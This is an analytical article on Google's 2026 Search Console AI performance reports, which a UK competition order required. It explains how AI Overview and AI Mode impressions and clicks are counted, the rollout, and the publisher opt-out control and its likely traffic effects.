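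The CMA had anticipated that Google might comply more broadly than required, because this could reduce the cost of running a separate system for Britain. This is plausible for the reports because the order already required Google to provide them to any site in the world that appeared in AI answers to British users. Including searches from other countries may therefore have required little extra work. This is an inference from the order, and the published decision does not attribute this explanation to Google.

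The documents establish a closer link for the opt-out than for the figures. Google told the CMA before the order that it expected to launch parts of the opt-out in June, and *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google would extend it worldwide. The CMA's August summary, *The publisher conduct requirement*, states that Google was already introducing "elements of enhanced transparency". This probably refers to the AI reports, but the summary does not name them.

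The timing also suggests a connection. The CMA proposed separate figures in January, Google announced its reports on the day of the order, and it began adding clicks two days before the deadline. The search software company SISTRIX asked in *Google must report AI search data in UK* whether the order and the reports were related, but offered no evidence that they were.

Google had other reasons to act. Microsoft had released its own AI report in February, site owners had been asking for separate data since 2024, and the European Commission was investigating Google's use of web content for AI. Of these pressures, only the British order imposed a legal duty to provide the figures and a deadline for doing so. The order therefore explains why Google had to report clicks by December better than it explains why Google released the figures worldwide.

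## June 2026: the first AI reports and how they count

On 3 June 2026, Google announced two reports whose only measure was the number of impressions. The Search report covered AI Overviews and AI Mode together, and the other covered the AI features in Discover. Each had a chart of impressions over time and a table that broke them down by page, country or date. The Search report could also break them down by device.

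The first users were a small group of site owners in the United Kingdom. Search Engine Roundtable noticed that the data seemed to start on 18 May, three weeks after Google fixed the fault that had distorted impressions for 50 weeks. The AI reports so avoid the faulty period, but they don't show how often AI answers linked to a site in the first two years of AI Overviews. Comparing May with June is also misleading, because May has only 14 days of data. A site with a steady 100 AI impressions a day would show 1,400 for May and 3,000 for June.

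Google does not show the Search report to owners whose sites have too few AI impressions. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More* (2026) quotes Google's explanation that the site "hasn't received enough impressions in generative AI features on Google Search". The explanation doesn't include a minimum, so an owner without a report can't tell whether AI answers never linked to the site or did so only occasionally.

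### What was missing

The reports did not include clicks, click-through rates, average positions, or the searches that had produced the AI answers. In Search Engine Journal's *Google Now Reports AI Search Impressions. Here's How To Read Them*, the search consultant Carolyn Shelby added that site owners could not see where in an answer a link appeared, or which passage of their page Google had used to support the answer. Practical Ecommerce's *Search Console's New AI Data Is a Start* pointed out that the reports also had no filter to separate AI Overviews from AI Mode. The CMA had accepted a combined total for the two.

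The overall performance report could not fill these gaps, because it still combined the AI data with the rest. Its "search appearance" breakdown separates special kinds of results, such as recipes, videos and job listings, but Google does not list AI Overviews or AI Mode among them.

Position is harder to report than the other missing figures. When Google added AI Mode to the overall report in 2025, its search advocate John Mueller wrote that there is "no objective way to map x/y/time to a 1D position", according to Search Engine Roundtable. A single rank has to represent a link's horizontal and vertical place on the screen and the moment it appears, but Google accepts the same simplification when it reports an average position for ordinary results. In September 2026 Mueller acknowledged that Search Console's AI reporting fell short on position data, as Montti (2026) reported in *Google Admits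 Search Console Reporting For AI Search Is Inadequate*.

At the launch, a Google spokesperson told Search Engine Roundtable that the company would introduce more metrics over time. Clicks followed in December.

### When a link gets an impression

Site owners have to piece the counting rules together from several help pages and a few replies that Mueller posted on the social network Bluesky. Google's help page *Generative AI performance report (Search)* defines impressions as the number of times a user saw links to the site in an AI feature. For details, it refers readers to Google's general page on impressions, which warns that the rules may change.

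A link in an AI Overview gets an impression only if it comes into view, while an ordinary result gets one as soon as the results page opens. If someone never scrolls or expands the overview, an ordinary result at the bottom of the page still gets an impression, but a link hidden in the overview at the top does not.

In June, Nicola Agius, director of SEO and Discover at the British newspaper publisher Reach, asked Mueller about cards that combine several articles. Agius asked whether a site gets an impression if only its icon is visible, or if its article is in the group but not even the icon shows. Mueller replied that impressions depend on links to the site. If a user has to activate something to see a link, the link counts only when the user does so. An icon would count if it linked to a page on the site, but he did not know whether icons alone have such links.

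Search Engine Journal's *Google's Mueller Explains How AI Search Impressions Get Counted* noted that Google's help page did not cover these cases. Mueller's answer does not fully cover them either, because Agius had mentioned a "main feed", which suggests Discover, and Mueller referred only to AI Overviews and AI Mode.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: When AI Performance Reports Count Impressions* (2026) quotes a similar answer Mueller gave on 1 July about links behind a "Show more" button. The search specialist Ann Smarty had asked whether such links get impressions in both the overall report and the AI report. Mueller wrote that a link counts when it is shown, for example after someone clicks to expand the list. He did not distinguish between the reports.

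This rule may explain why some owners find their sites in more AI answers than the report seems to show. An owner checking by hand is likely to open every list of sources, but ordinary readers have less reason to.

If an AI Overview recommends "the lawn guide from Smith's Garden" in plain text, without a link, Smith's Garden gets no impression. The same is true if the name links to another Google search, because Google counts only links that lead out of its results. In Google's example of an information panel, a page with both a text link and an image link gets only one impression, and the same should apply to an AI answer that links to one page three times.

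In AI Mode, Google treats each follow-up question as a new query. If AI Mode links to the same lawn guide in five successive responses, the guide can get five impressions from one person.

Google is less clear about whether a link in AI Mode has to come into view to be counted. Its general page states that condition for AI Overviews but not for AI Mode. PPC Land reports that standard rules apply to AI Mode and takes them to include the condition. Mueller's replies also suggest this, since a link below the edge of the screen would hardly count as "shown". But the standard rule for ordinary results doesn't include the condition. The two readings could produce quite different totals for links near the end of a long response.

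According to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Discover)*, a link in Discover must come into view to count as an impression, even if it is in a row of cards that scrolls sideways, and each result gets at most one impression per session. The help page does not define a session, so it is unclear whether someone who sees the same item in the morning and again in the evening adds one impression or two.

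Both reports leave out Search Labs, Google's programme for people who volunteer to test unfinished features. A site owner who has joined it may see links to their site in experimental AI answers that the reports don't count.

### Counting by property and by page

In the Search report, the chart and the tables by country, device and date count by property, while the page table counts by page.

Google counts everything in the Discover report by page. Two AI items from the same site in one Discover list therefore add two impressions to the chart, while two links in one AI Overview add only one to the Search chart. A site owner who compares the two totals could easily overestimate Discover's share. The Discover chart may also leave out days with very few impressions, although Google includes them in the total, so the visible days can add up to less than the total.

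Each table shows at most 1,000 rows, while the chart total also includes pages beyond that limit. This matters mainly for large sites, where the row limit can lower the table's sum while counting by page raises it, so the sum can match the chart total even when many pages are missing. Suppose a news site has 50,000 AI impressions counted by property, as in the chart, and 57,000 counted by page, as in the table. If the 1,000 pages in the table account for 48,000 of the 57,000, the table's sum is 2,000 below the chart total, but the table omits 9,000 page impressions.

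As in the overall report, Google assigns most of the data to a page's canonical URL. In the Discover report, a page does not appear in the table if its canonical URL belongs to another property. An owner who has registered only m.example.com could therefore find its mobile pages missing because Google had credited their impressions to desktop URLs. Google says that one canonical URL may represent versions of a page in different languages, so impressions of a Spanish translation could be credited to the English original.

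Google counts impressions separately for each property, so an owner who registers two sections of a site as separate properties and adds their totals can count the same search twice. If one AI Overview links to a page in each section, both sections get an impression, but a property that covers the whole site gets only one.

### Dates, recent data and downloads

Google assigns impressions to days in Pacific Time, which is eight hours behind London for most of the year. A search at 7 a.m. on Tuesday in London counts towards Monday. If a London newspaper publishes an article early in the morning, the report may show the article's first impressions on the day before publication. Server logs kept in British time will not match the report day by day, even if both are correct.

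The overall report has one exception, a 24-hour view that uses the local time of the owner's browser. Google's announcement lists hourly figures for the AI reports too. These probably also use local time, because the help pages say that dates and times work as they do in the corresponding ordinary reports.

Weeks run from Sunday to Saturday, and the first or last week on a chart may be incomplete. An owner who looks at a weekly chart on a Wednesday may see a sharp drop at the end because the week is not over.

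Google marks the newest figures with a dotted line because they are preliminary and can still change over the next few hours. According to Google, data for the overall report usually appear within two to three days. The AI report for Search shares the overall report's usual limits, so a fall on the most recent day is weak evidence that AI answers have stopped linking to a site.

In Search Console, a tilde or a dash means that a number is unavailable or cannot be calculated, but the downloaded file shows a zero. In the overall report, for example, a tilde can stand for a number that was too small to appear in a comparison between two countries. Someone working only from the file would wrongly conclude that the site had no impressions in that country.

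### One reader, counted in both reports

Suppose a gardening site has three pages about lawns. Page A explains how to remove weeds, page B how to prevent them, and page C reviews weed killers. Someone in London searches on a phone for "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". The AI Overview shows links to A and B and hides a link to C behind a "Show more" button. Page A also ranks third among the ordinary results below. The same person then asks in AI Mode which methods are safe for dogs, and the response shows a link to A again.

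In the AI report, the first search adds one impression to the chart, because A and B belong to the same property. The follow-up is a new query, so it adds a second. In the page table, A has two impressions and B has one. C has none, because its link never came into view. The country table shows two impressions for the United Kingdom, and the device table shows two for mobile.

If the reader had opened the hidden list, C would have gained one impression in the page table. The chart would have stayed at two, because the site already had an impression for that search.

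The overall report also includes the ordinary result, but Google states that all results for the same query that point to the same property count as one impression. In its example, a search returns three pages from one pet shop's site, and the property gets one impression. By this rule, the first search adds one impression to the gardening site's overall chart, and the follow-up adds another.

Page A appeared twice on the first results page, once in the overview and once as an ordinary result. In January 2026 Mueller confirmed that an address shown in both places gets one impression. Page A therefore has two impressions in the overall report's page table, one from each query. Page B has one, and page C has one only if the reader opened the list.

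| | C unopened | C opened |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI report, chart | 2 | 2 |
| AI report, page A | 2 | 2 |
| AI report, page B | 1 | 1 |
| AI report, page C | 0 | 1 |
| Overall report, chart | 2 | 2 |
| Overall report, page A | 2 | 2 |
| Overall report, page B | 1 | 1 |
| Overall report, page C | 0 | 1 |

The two reports show identical numbers, although only the overall report includes ordinary results. Page A's third-place ranking does not appear in either.

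Some of these steps are inferences. Google's rule on follow-ups refers to questions asked within AI Mode, but the reader here came from an ordinary results page. The rule very likely still applies, because Google treats even a switch from web to image results for the same words as a new query.

Another inference is that the AI report counts page A's link in the overview even though A also appears as an ordinary result below it. The report's definition mentions only links in AI features, so an ordinary result should make no difference. Google's rule for the search appearance breakdown supports this reading, because a page that appears in several special formats in one session gets one impression for each format, even though the overall chart does not add them together.

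The count of two impressions in the overall chart depends on a smaller assumption, that links in an AI Overview are "results" under the rule about properties. The written rule does not mention AI links, and Mueller's confirmation covered one page appearing in two places, not two pages of the same site. If Google counted the links separately, the chart would show more than two.

A filter can raise the total even when it excludes no pages. Suppose the addresses of all three pages contain the word "lawn", and the owner filters the AI report for that word. The chart then counts by page, so with C opened, the total rises from two to four. Google warns that page filters in the overall report can cause a similar increase, sometimes a very large one.

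### Why subtraction does not give ordinary impressions

Although the overall report includes the AI data, subtracting the AI total from the overall total doesn't reliably give a site's ordinary impressions. In the example, the subtraction gives 2 − 2 = 0 for the site, and it also gives zero for page A alone. But page A was an ordinary result on the first results page and would have had an impression there even without the overview.

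The result can also depend on whether the reader pressed a button to reveal a link. Suppose the overview's only link to the site is a hidden link to page A, and A again ranks as an ordinary result below. If the reader leaves the link hidden, the overall report shows one impression and the AI report none, so subtraction correctly gives one ordinary impression. If the reader reveals it, both reports show one impression, and subtraction gives zero even though the ordinary result was still on the page.

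What the subtraction actually gives is the number of searches in which the site appeared only outside the AI features. It leaves out searches in which the site appeared both ways. The full calculation, if Google counts as inferred above, is:

ordinary impressions = overall impressions − AI impressions + impressions from searches with both

Google does not report how many impressions are counted in both the overall and AI totals. If a site has 10,000 overall impressions and 4,000 AI impressions in a month, the overlap could be anything from zero to 4,000, so its ordinary impressions could be anywhere between 6,000 and 10,000.

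The error can also create a false trend. Suppose the site's AI impressions rise to 5,000 the next month while its overall impressions stay at 10,000. Subtracting makes ordinary impressions appear to fall from 6,000 to 5,000. But if AI Overviews had just started linking to the site on 1,000 searches where it already ranked, its ordinary impressions would not have changed.

Even this range requires matching data from the two reports. The AI report for Search uses data from the overall report's "Web" search type, so the owner has to select that type in the overall report. Both reports must also cover the same dates. A page filter changes how Google counts, so it must be applied to both reports or to neither.

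Adding the two totals would be wrong too, because it would count the AI impressions twice. Shelby also advises owners not to mix AI impressions with ordinary ones, since a link supporting an AI answer differs from a separate search result. She suggests comparing each page's AI impressions with its overall impressions, but the overall figure already includes the AI impressions, so her advice is hard to follow with these reports. A page with 500 impressions in each report might have appeared only in AI answers, or it might also have ranked as an ordinary result in many of the same searches.

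Separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode would narrow the range. AI Mode has no list of ordinary results beside its response, so only AI Overviews can create an overlap. If 1,500 of the site's 4,000 AI impressions came from AI Mode, the overlap could be at most 2,500, and the site would have between 6,000 and 8,500 ordinary impressions.

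## June to August 2026: the reports reach all sites

Google took almost three months to extend the AI reports to every site. In its 3 June post, Google promised them first to "a subset of website owners in the UK", along with the new opt-out control. Search Engine Roundtable noted that only sites with .co.uk addresses seemed to have access.

By 23 June some owners could also see the Search report for sites in India, the United States and Switzerland. John Mueller of Google wrote that the company was gradually adding sites and reviewing feedback, according to *Google Search Console AI performance reports rolling out to more users* by Barry Schwartz, who runs Search Engine Roundtable. Schwartz got the report for his own site on 9 July.

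On 11 August Schwartz wrote in Search Engine Roundtable that the reports seemed to be live for everyone, because he had found them in all of the roughly 25 accounts he checked. He corrected the article after Mueller confirmed it was "not yet every domain". Checking 25 sites cannot distinguish a complete rollout from a nearly complete one. If 5% of sites still lacked access, 25 sites picked at random would all have it about 28% of the time (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28).

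Google declared the rollout complete on 31 August. According to Search Engine Journal, its help pages still described a partial rollout that day. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control*, wrote that everyone "should soon have access". The next day's article, Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026), began "For real this time".

Accounts that date the change to June refer to the announcement and the release to the first British sites, while those that give early August probably rely on the premature news of 11 August. Google added its note about the worldwide release to its June post, so that page now shows both dates. Practical Ecommerce also called the Search report "widely available" while Google was still adding sites.

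During the summer, a site owner without a report could not tell whether Google had not yet extended the reports to the site or the site had too few AI impressions. After August, the second explanation became much more likely.

### What impressions could show on their own

Until December, the reports showed which pages AI answers linked to, in which countries people saw the links, and whether the numbers were rising or falling. The list of pages was probably the most useful part. *A small insight into Ai search performance* (Rand, 2026), an article for marketing managers at industrial companies, suggested looking for technical articles or case studies that appear repeatedly, because Google evidently finds them useful for answering questions. The list leaves out pages that Google used without linking to.

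In August the search consultant Carolyn Shelby proposed in Search Engine Journal that site owners compare each page's AI impressions with its performance in the overall report. She would start with pages that do modestly in ordinary results but often appear in AI answers. Such a page may contain a definition, statistic or comparison that Google can easily use, and the owner could look for features that several of these pages share.

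A page that ranks well but rarely appears in AI answers is harder to interpret. Shelby suggests checking whether its main information is hidden in tabs, images or scripts, and Practical Ecommerce advises owners to improve the structure of high-traffic pages that have few AI impressions. But as Shelby acknowledges, Google may not show AI answers for the searches that bring people to the page. The page may even get more traffic as a result, since Agarwal and Sen found that AI Overviews take clicks from the ordinary results below them. Owners who can't see those searches can't tell whether the page needs work.

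Trends are also ambiguous, because a site's AI impressions depend on at least three things:

AI impressions = AI answers on the site's subjects × share of answers that link to the site × share of those links that come into view

Suppose people see 20,000 AI answers about lawns in June. A gardening site has a link in 10% of them, and half of its links come into view, which gives it 1,000 impressions. In July people see 30,000 such answers, and the site has a link in only 8%. Half of its links again come into view, so its impressions rise to 1,200 even though Google links to it in a smaller share of answers.

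The last factor can change even if the site doesn't. In late August, Search Engine Land reported that Google was "dynamically expanding" AI Overviews for some searches, which could bring more links into view.

Shelby warns against concluding that a change to one heading caused a rise seen three days later. She would give more weight to a lasting rise after a substantial revision. Comparing the revised pages with similar unrevised ones would strengthen this evidence. If impressions rise by 30% for ten revised pages about lawns and by 25% for ten similar unrevised pages, only about a 4% increase can be attributed to the revision (1.30 ÷ 1.25 = 1.04), and even that could be due to chance.

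### What impressions could not show

Rand gives the example of a page that appeared 500 times in AI answers and asks, "But appeared in response to what?" In the overall report, the owner might see that people had searched for "industrial widget suppliers" and could judge whether the page was reaching potential customers. The AI report did not include these searches. Rand concedes that a conventional list of searches might not work for AI answers, because ten people can ask the same question in ten ways and a follow-up may make sense only alongside earlier questions. This is a good reason not to expect a complete list, but Google could still group similar questions by subject.

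The reports also gave every impression the same weight, whether the link was at the top of an answer or last in a long list that someone had opened. A site owner whose impressions doubled might have gained prominent links or obscure ones.

Impressions also could not show whether an answer was accurate. If a page on a gardening site warns that a weed killer is dangerous to dogs, and an AI answer links to that page but calls the product safe, the site still gets an impression. The owner would probably prefer that the site not appear in that answer, but would see only a higher impression count.

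The most common complaint was that the reports did not record visits. The consultant Dan Taylor argued in Search Engine Journal's *Google’s ‘Generative AI’ Search Console Data Is A Trap For Marketers* (2026) that an impression without a click has no economic value to a business. He warned that marketing teams could report growing impressions while visits and sales collapsed. The warning is reasonable, but "no value" goes too far, because someone may remember a shop's name from an AI answer and visit it a week later. Taylor himself advises companies to track how often AI answers cite their brand, which would make little sense if only clicks mattered. The reports could not show how often such later visits happen, so a company could not use them to support a claim that it benefited greatly from being seen.

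Taylor also criticised the average position in the overall report, which includes links in AI answers. He described a page that appears in an AI Overview at position 1 and as the fourth ordinary result for the same search, and said Search Console would record an average of 2.5. Under Google's rules, the position for that search should be 1, the rank of the site's highest link. This makes the problem Taylor describes worse, because the page could fall from fourth to ninth among the ordinary results and its recorded position for the search would still be 1.

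### Adding AI and ordinary impressions together

Shelby advised owners not to add AI impressions to ordinary ones and call the result "total search visibility". She also advised against calculating a blended CTR, a single rate for both kinds of link. She accepted that anyone could work one out but doubted that it would mean anything. She argued that an ordinary result is a separate listing that Google presents for the searcher to consider, whereas in an AI answer Google mainly offers the text, and a link may be prominent, one of many, or hidden until the user opens a list.

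Google's overall performance report already combined AI data with data from ordinary results. Google announced on 3 June that the AI data would remain in that report to show a site's "overall visibility" in Search. The report also counts clicks on links in AI answers, so its CTR is mixed even if site owners do no calculations of their own. To find the CTR of ordinary results, owners would have had to subtract both AI impressions and AI clicks, but Google did not yet report AI clicks.

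Shelby's advice is sound for anyone who judges a page by changes in its CTR. Suppose a page gets 10,000 ordinary impressions and 400 clicks every month. AI Mode adds 2,000 impressions and 20 clicks in one month, then 10,000 and 100 in the next. The overall CTR falls from 3.5% to 2.5%, although the page got 80 more visits. An owner who saw only the overall report might rewrite a title that was working well.

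The blended CTR still reflects how often a page's appearance anywhere in the results led to a visit. When a page appears in an AI Overview and again among the ordinary results below, the reader can choose between two links to it, but the overall report counts one impression. A shop can therefore use the blended CTR to see how often being shown on Google leads to a visit, but not to compare AI answers with ordinary results.

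The mixture also makes it easier to compare a page's AI impressions with its overall impressions. If Google counts impressions as its rules suggest, the overall figure covers all the searches in which the page appeared, and the AI figure covers those in which an AI answer linked to it. Dividing the AI figure by the overall figure then gives the share of the page's search appearances that included an AI link, provided that both reports cover the same dates and the overall report is set to "Web" results. For example, a page with 800 overall impressions and 600 AI impressions had a visible AI link in 75% of the searches in which it appeared.

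This page might have appeared among the ordinary results in only 200 of those searches, which would make it one of the unusual pages Shelby wants owners to find. Her chart of ordinary and AI visibility could still show it as strong in both.

### "Billions of clicks" a week

While site owners were waiting for click figures, Google published a total for all websites. On 17 July Nick Fox, the company's senior vice president for knowledge and information, responded on LinkedIn to the concern that AI would stop people from visiting websites. He wrote that Google's AI search features alone were now bringing websites "billions of clicks" a week, and repeated that Search as a whole sent billions of clicks a day, a figure Reid had used in August 2025.

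The weekly figure was new. Search Engine Journal's *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* found no earlier click figure from Google for its AI features alone. It also pointed out that Fox gave no baseline, denominator or method. PPC Land quoted one reply to Fox that called billions of clicks "a vanity metric without a denominator".

Without the missing numbers, Fox's wording is consistent with AI features accounting for very different shares of clicks. If Search sent 5 billion clicks a day, or 35 billion a week, and AI features accounted for 2 billion of the weekly total, their share would be about 6%. If Search sent 2 billion a day, or 14 billion a week, and AI features accounted for 7 billion of the weekly total, their share would be 50%. Fox's wording is also consistent with the experiment by Agarwal and Sen, in which links inside AI Overviews received about 8% of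 all clicks.

In June, Google said AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users. Two billion clicks a week would be less than one click a week per user, even without counting people who used only AI Mode.

Search Engine Roundtable noted that Fox did not say Google was sending more clicks than before it introduced AI features. Google could still be sending billions of clicks a week after a large drop, or the clicks could come from searches that people would not otherwise have made. In *Google Says It Still Sends ‘Billions of Clicks’ to Websites*, the blog Pixel Envy took the figure mainly as evidence of Google's dominance in web search, and sarcastically wished that Google had "some kind of dashboard or console" for such data.

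Search Engine Journal's main objection was that no site could check the figure, because the AI reports contained no clicks. Adding clicks would only partly solve this, because owners could see clicks to their own sites but still could not verify a total for the whole web. Google could have made the statement much more useful by also publishing the total number of AI impressions, which would have given a click-through rate that owners could later compare with their own.

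Fox's figure shows that Google could count clicks from AI features separately by July. Google said it left them out of the reports because it was still working with site owners to learn which data would help them. Schwartz rejected this explanation and wrote that Google did not want owners to compare the click-through rates of AI answers and ordinary results. Schwartz may be right, but the delay does not prove it. A company-wide total needs less preparation than a report that must be correct for every page of every site, and Google had said from the start that it would add more figures.

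### A start, or a trap

Most search specialists welcomed the separate data but complained that it left out clicks. Glenn Gabe wrote, "AI reporting coming to GSC [Google Search Console]! Awesome! No click data. NOT Awesome." The consultant Aleyda Solís also noted that the reports didn't show clicks or what people had asked, but concluded that "it's a start". Search Engine Journal's *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* quoted both comments in June.

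Suganthan Mohanadasan, another search specialist, came to a similar view before he had access. In *AI search data is in Search Console now*, he recommended treating AI impressions as "a visibility number, not a traffic one". He valued seeing for the first time which pages appeared in AI answers. He also correctly expected click data to follow, because the British order required it from December.

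A more enthusiastic comment in The Keyword predicted that site owners could stop paying for tools with "fake data" and compare their traffic from Google's AI with traffic from ChatGPT. The first prediction was partly justified, because Google's count covers real users, while commercial trackers test a chosen list of searches. But trackers can show which searches produced a link, and Google's reports could not. The comparison with ChatGPT was premature, because Google's reports count impressions rather than traffic. Rand observed that they also contain nothing about ChatGPT or other companies' AI products, but he judged them better than useless.

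Others saw the omission of clicks as a sign of Google's intentions. Joy Hawkins, who owns the search agency Sterling Sky, wrote that she could "only imagine why they wouldn't include clicks". Barry Adams told SISTRIX that every other performance report in Search Console included clicks and found their absence "quite telling". Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who had supported the CMA's work, told SISTRIX that publishers needed click data to gain leverage over Google.

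The lack of click data mattered most to owners who were considering the opt-out control. The consultant Natalie Arney described the control as an exit door and the reports as a way to see "what it would cost to walk through it". Impressions could show only part of what a site would lose. For example, two newspapers with 100,000 AI impressions a month each would have seen the same total in their reports in the summer of 2026, even if one had a click-through rate of 0.2% and would lose 200 visits a month by opting out, while the other had a rate of 2% and would lose 2,000.

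In July, Search Engine Roundtable's *Large Publishers Strongly Considering Blocking Google Search Completely* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal article that named USA Today, Politico and Reuters among publishers considering blocking Google from their sites altogether. They complained that Google no longer sent enough visitors in return for their content, a problem that a count of how often their links appeared did not address.

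During the autumn, Google gave no date for adding the missing figures. On 2 November, a month before the British deadline, it had nothing to announce about adding more AI data, according to Southern's *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (2026). Google added the click figures four weeks later.

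## June to December 2026: the setting that keeps a site out of AI answers

Along with the AI reports, Google released a setting in Search Console that removes a site from its AI features. Google began testing it with British site owners on 3 June and started to act on their choices on 17 June, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*. Some owners in the United States had the control in July, and on 31 August Schwartz reported that Google was extending it worldwide. Google is legally required to offer such a control for AI answers shown in the United Kingdom.

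When an owner opts out, Google stops linking to the site in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, and stops using its pages as sources for answers there. The owner cannot leave one of these features and stay in the others. David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers that sets standards for AI companies' use of news, argued that this makes publishers hesitate to opt out, because AI summaries can be prominent in Discover (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*).

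### Which pages the control covers

Google includes every site in its AI features by default. Google's help page *Search generative AI control* describes three choices for each property: include it, exclude it, or follow the choice made for the larger property that contains it. If a site's owner excludes example.com, the section example.com/lawns/ is excluded too, unless someone has set that section to be included. The owner can also exclude only the section.

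An owner who has registered only one version of a site's address can end up excluding only part of the site. Excluding the property for www.example.com does not exclude the same pages at example.com. Excluding the whole domain covers both addresses, unless one has its own setting.

A change to the setting generally takes a few days to work, and stored copies can delay it further, so data from the first days is not a reliable measure of its effect. The setting does not override a shop's separate decisions about supplying product listings through Google's Merchant Center or buying ads.

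### How it differs from the older tools

Site owners already had several ways to restrict Google, but none removed a site from AI Overviews and left its ordinary results intact.

| Tool | What it stops | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out control | Links and grounding in Google's AI search features | Ordinary results, snippets and AI training |
| "nosnippet" instruction | The extract under an ordinary result, and use of the page in AI Overviews | The page's link in ordinary results |
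| Google-Extended | Training of Gemini models, and grounding in the Gemini app and Google's cloud service Vertex AI | Links and grounding in AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| "noindex" instruction | Any appearance of the page in Google Search | The site's other pages |
| Blocking Googlebot in robots.txt | Google's reading of the blocked pages | Addresses Google already knows, which may still appear in results |

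The "nosnippet" instruction came closest to keeping a site out of AI answers, but it leaves readers little more than a title to judge a page by, so the site may lose ordinary clicks. Owners can easily confuse the opt-out control with Google-Extended, an instruction in a site's robots.txt file, which tells automated programs what they may use. An owner who objects to both AI answers and AI training needs both tools. However, Google told the CMA that it could not feasibly remove content it had already added to its models.

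In Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*, Paul Bannister of the advertising company Raptive compared the control to a light switch that leaves the power plant running. He wanted publishers to be able to keep their content out of training and stop Google's AI from using it to write answers. Google says the control stops its AI from using a site's content to write answers within Search. Keeping content out of training depends on Google-Extended and applies only to future training.

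### What Google promises about ranking

Google says it will not use a site's choice as a ranking signal in the rest of Search. The CMA's order makes this promise binding in Britain. Google may not lower a site in the ordinary results or remove its snippets because it opted out (PPC Land, 2026). The CMA accepts that Google may be unable to prevent every indirect effect on its rankings. It also banned penalties because publishers might fear that Google would downrank them in other countries for opting out in Britain.

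Site owners will find the promise hard to check in Search Console. The overall report records only a site's highest link for each search. If a page ranks fourth among the ordinary results and also has a link in an AI Overview at position 1, it will seem to fall from 1 to 4 when the site opts out, which an owner might mistake for a penalty.

Tobitt (2026), in *‘Travesty’ if publishers don’t take up chance to opt out*, wrote that Google had also reportedly threatened to leave publishers out of its trial AI deals if they opted out of AI Overviews. The order may not prevent this, because its ban on penalties concerns ordinary search and the CMA's notes allow Google to negotiate agreements with publishers about their use of the control.

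### Top Stories inside AI Overviews

For news sites, the control may also affect Top Stories, the row of headlines that Google shows for topical searches. In July, *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google was putting these rows inside AI Overviews. NewzDash, which sells tracking of news sites' visibility, looked at results for trending news that included Top Stories. The row was inside an AI Overview in 15.5% of those results in the United States and 17.46% in the United Kingdom. Search Engine Journal noted that NewzDash had not published its sample sizes or collection dates.

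NewzDash also found that the row inside the overview and the usual separate row did not appear together, so a publisher excluded from the row inside the overview would have no separate row to appear in. John Shehata, who runs NewzDash, expected that opting out would "likely remove publishers" from the rows inside overviews.

Google has not confirmed this. Under the rules on its help page, opted-out sites are excluded from AI features, but the page does not cover ordinary features shown inside an AI feature. The question was still open on 1 December, according to Wilson-Beales. The British ban on penalties may not settle it, because the ban applies only outside the AI features.

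If a British newspaper gets 20,000 clicks a month from Top Stories on trending topics, and those clicks are spread evenly over the results, roughly 3,500 of them (17.46%) come from rows inside AI Overviews and might be at stake. The real number could be lower, because people who read the overview may be less likely to open an article.

### Clicks exposed by opting out

Since December, owners have been able to see how many clicks their sites get from the AI features. Wilson-Beales suggests adding the AI clicks from Search and Discover to find the traffic that opting out would expose. He cautions that this is not the traffic the site would lose, because some readers may arrive through ordinary results instead, and the site may also win back other readers. The three quantities are related as follows:

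exposed clicks = AI clicks in Search + AI clicks in Discover

lost clicks = exposed clicks − clicks that move to the site's ordinary links

net change = clicks won back − lost clicks

Suppose a newspaper gets 4,000 AI clicks a month, 3,000 in Search and 1,000 in Discover, all of which it could lose by opting out. After it opts out, 600 of those readers still find it through an ordinary link, and it loses the other 3,400. Another 400 people, who would have read the AI answer without visiting the newspaper, now open one of its articles because the answer no longer contains its reporting. The newspaper ends up with 3,000 fewer clicks a month.

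A second newspaper also has 4,000 exposed clicks, but it ranks near the top of the ordinary results and publishes more material that readers cannot find elsewhere. If 2,500 readers move to its ordinary links, it loses 1,500 clicks. If it also wins back 1,800 clicks, it gains 300 overall. These numbers are invented, and a net gain may be rare, but the AI reports would show the same 4,000 clicks for both newspapers.

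Readers probably have fewer ways to reach the site from Discover than from Search. Someone who doesn't see a link to the site in an AI Overview can scroll down to the ordinary results, but a Discover user depends on Google to show the article as an ordinary card.

Wilson-Beales found nothing in Google's help pages about whether the AI report counts clicks on Top Stories headlines inside an overview. If it does not, and opting out removes those headlines, the exposed total is too low.

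An owner could better estimate the net change in clicks by opting out only one section of the site. Suppose clicks to a gardening site's excluded lawn section fall by 12%, while clicks to its rose section, which is not excluded, fall by 4%. The opt-out would then account for a fall of about 8% (0.88 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 0.92), provided the two sections would otherwise have followed the same trend. The test would fail if Google replaced the lawn pages in its answers with pages from another section of the site.

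### When only one site leaves

Google warns site owners that if they opt out, content from other sites will remain in its AI features and "may appear similar to yours". Search Engine Land argued that users would notice little difference and that only the brands eligible to appear would change. If a newspaper opts out to protect an exclusive story, Google may still base its answer on a competitor's summary of it.

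Agarwal and Sen hid whole overviews in their experiment. When a single site opts out, people still see the overview, so the experiment does not predict what a site would gain by leaving.

Suppose ten gardening sites evenly split the clicks from 10,000 searches about lawns. At 0.38 clicks per search, the experiment's rate for people who saw an overview, each site gets 380 clicks, including 30 from links in the overview. If one site opts out, it loses those 30 and perhaps regains 10 through its ordinary results, leaving it with 360. The other nine can take its place in the overview. If all ten opted out and Google could no longer write the overview, the rate might rise to the 0.61 found without overviews, giving each site 610 clicks. Every site would gain, but none can bring this about alone, and Google might still write the overview from forums or an encyclopedia.

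The CMA addressed part of this problem by including publishers based abroad in its order. Otherwise, traffic could have gone to foreign competitors that had no way to withdraw from AI answers. Publishers that withdraw could still lose traffic to competitors that choose to stay.

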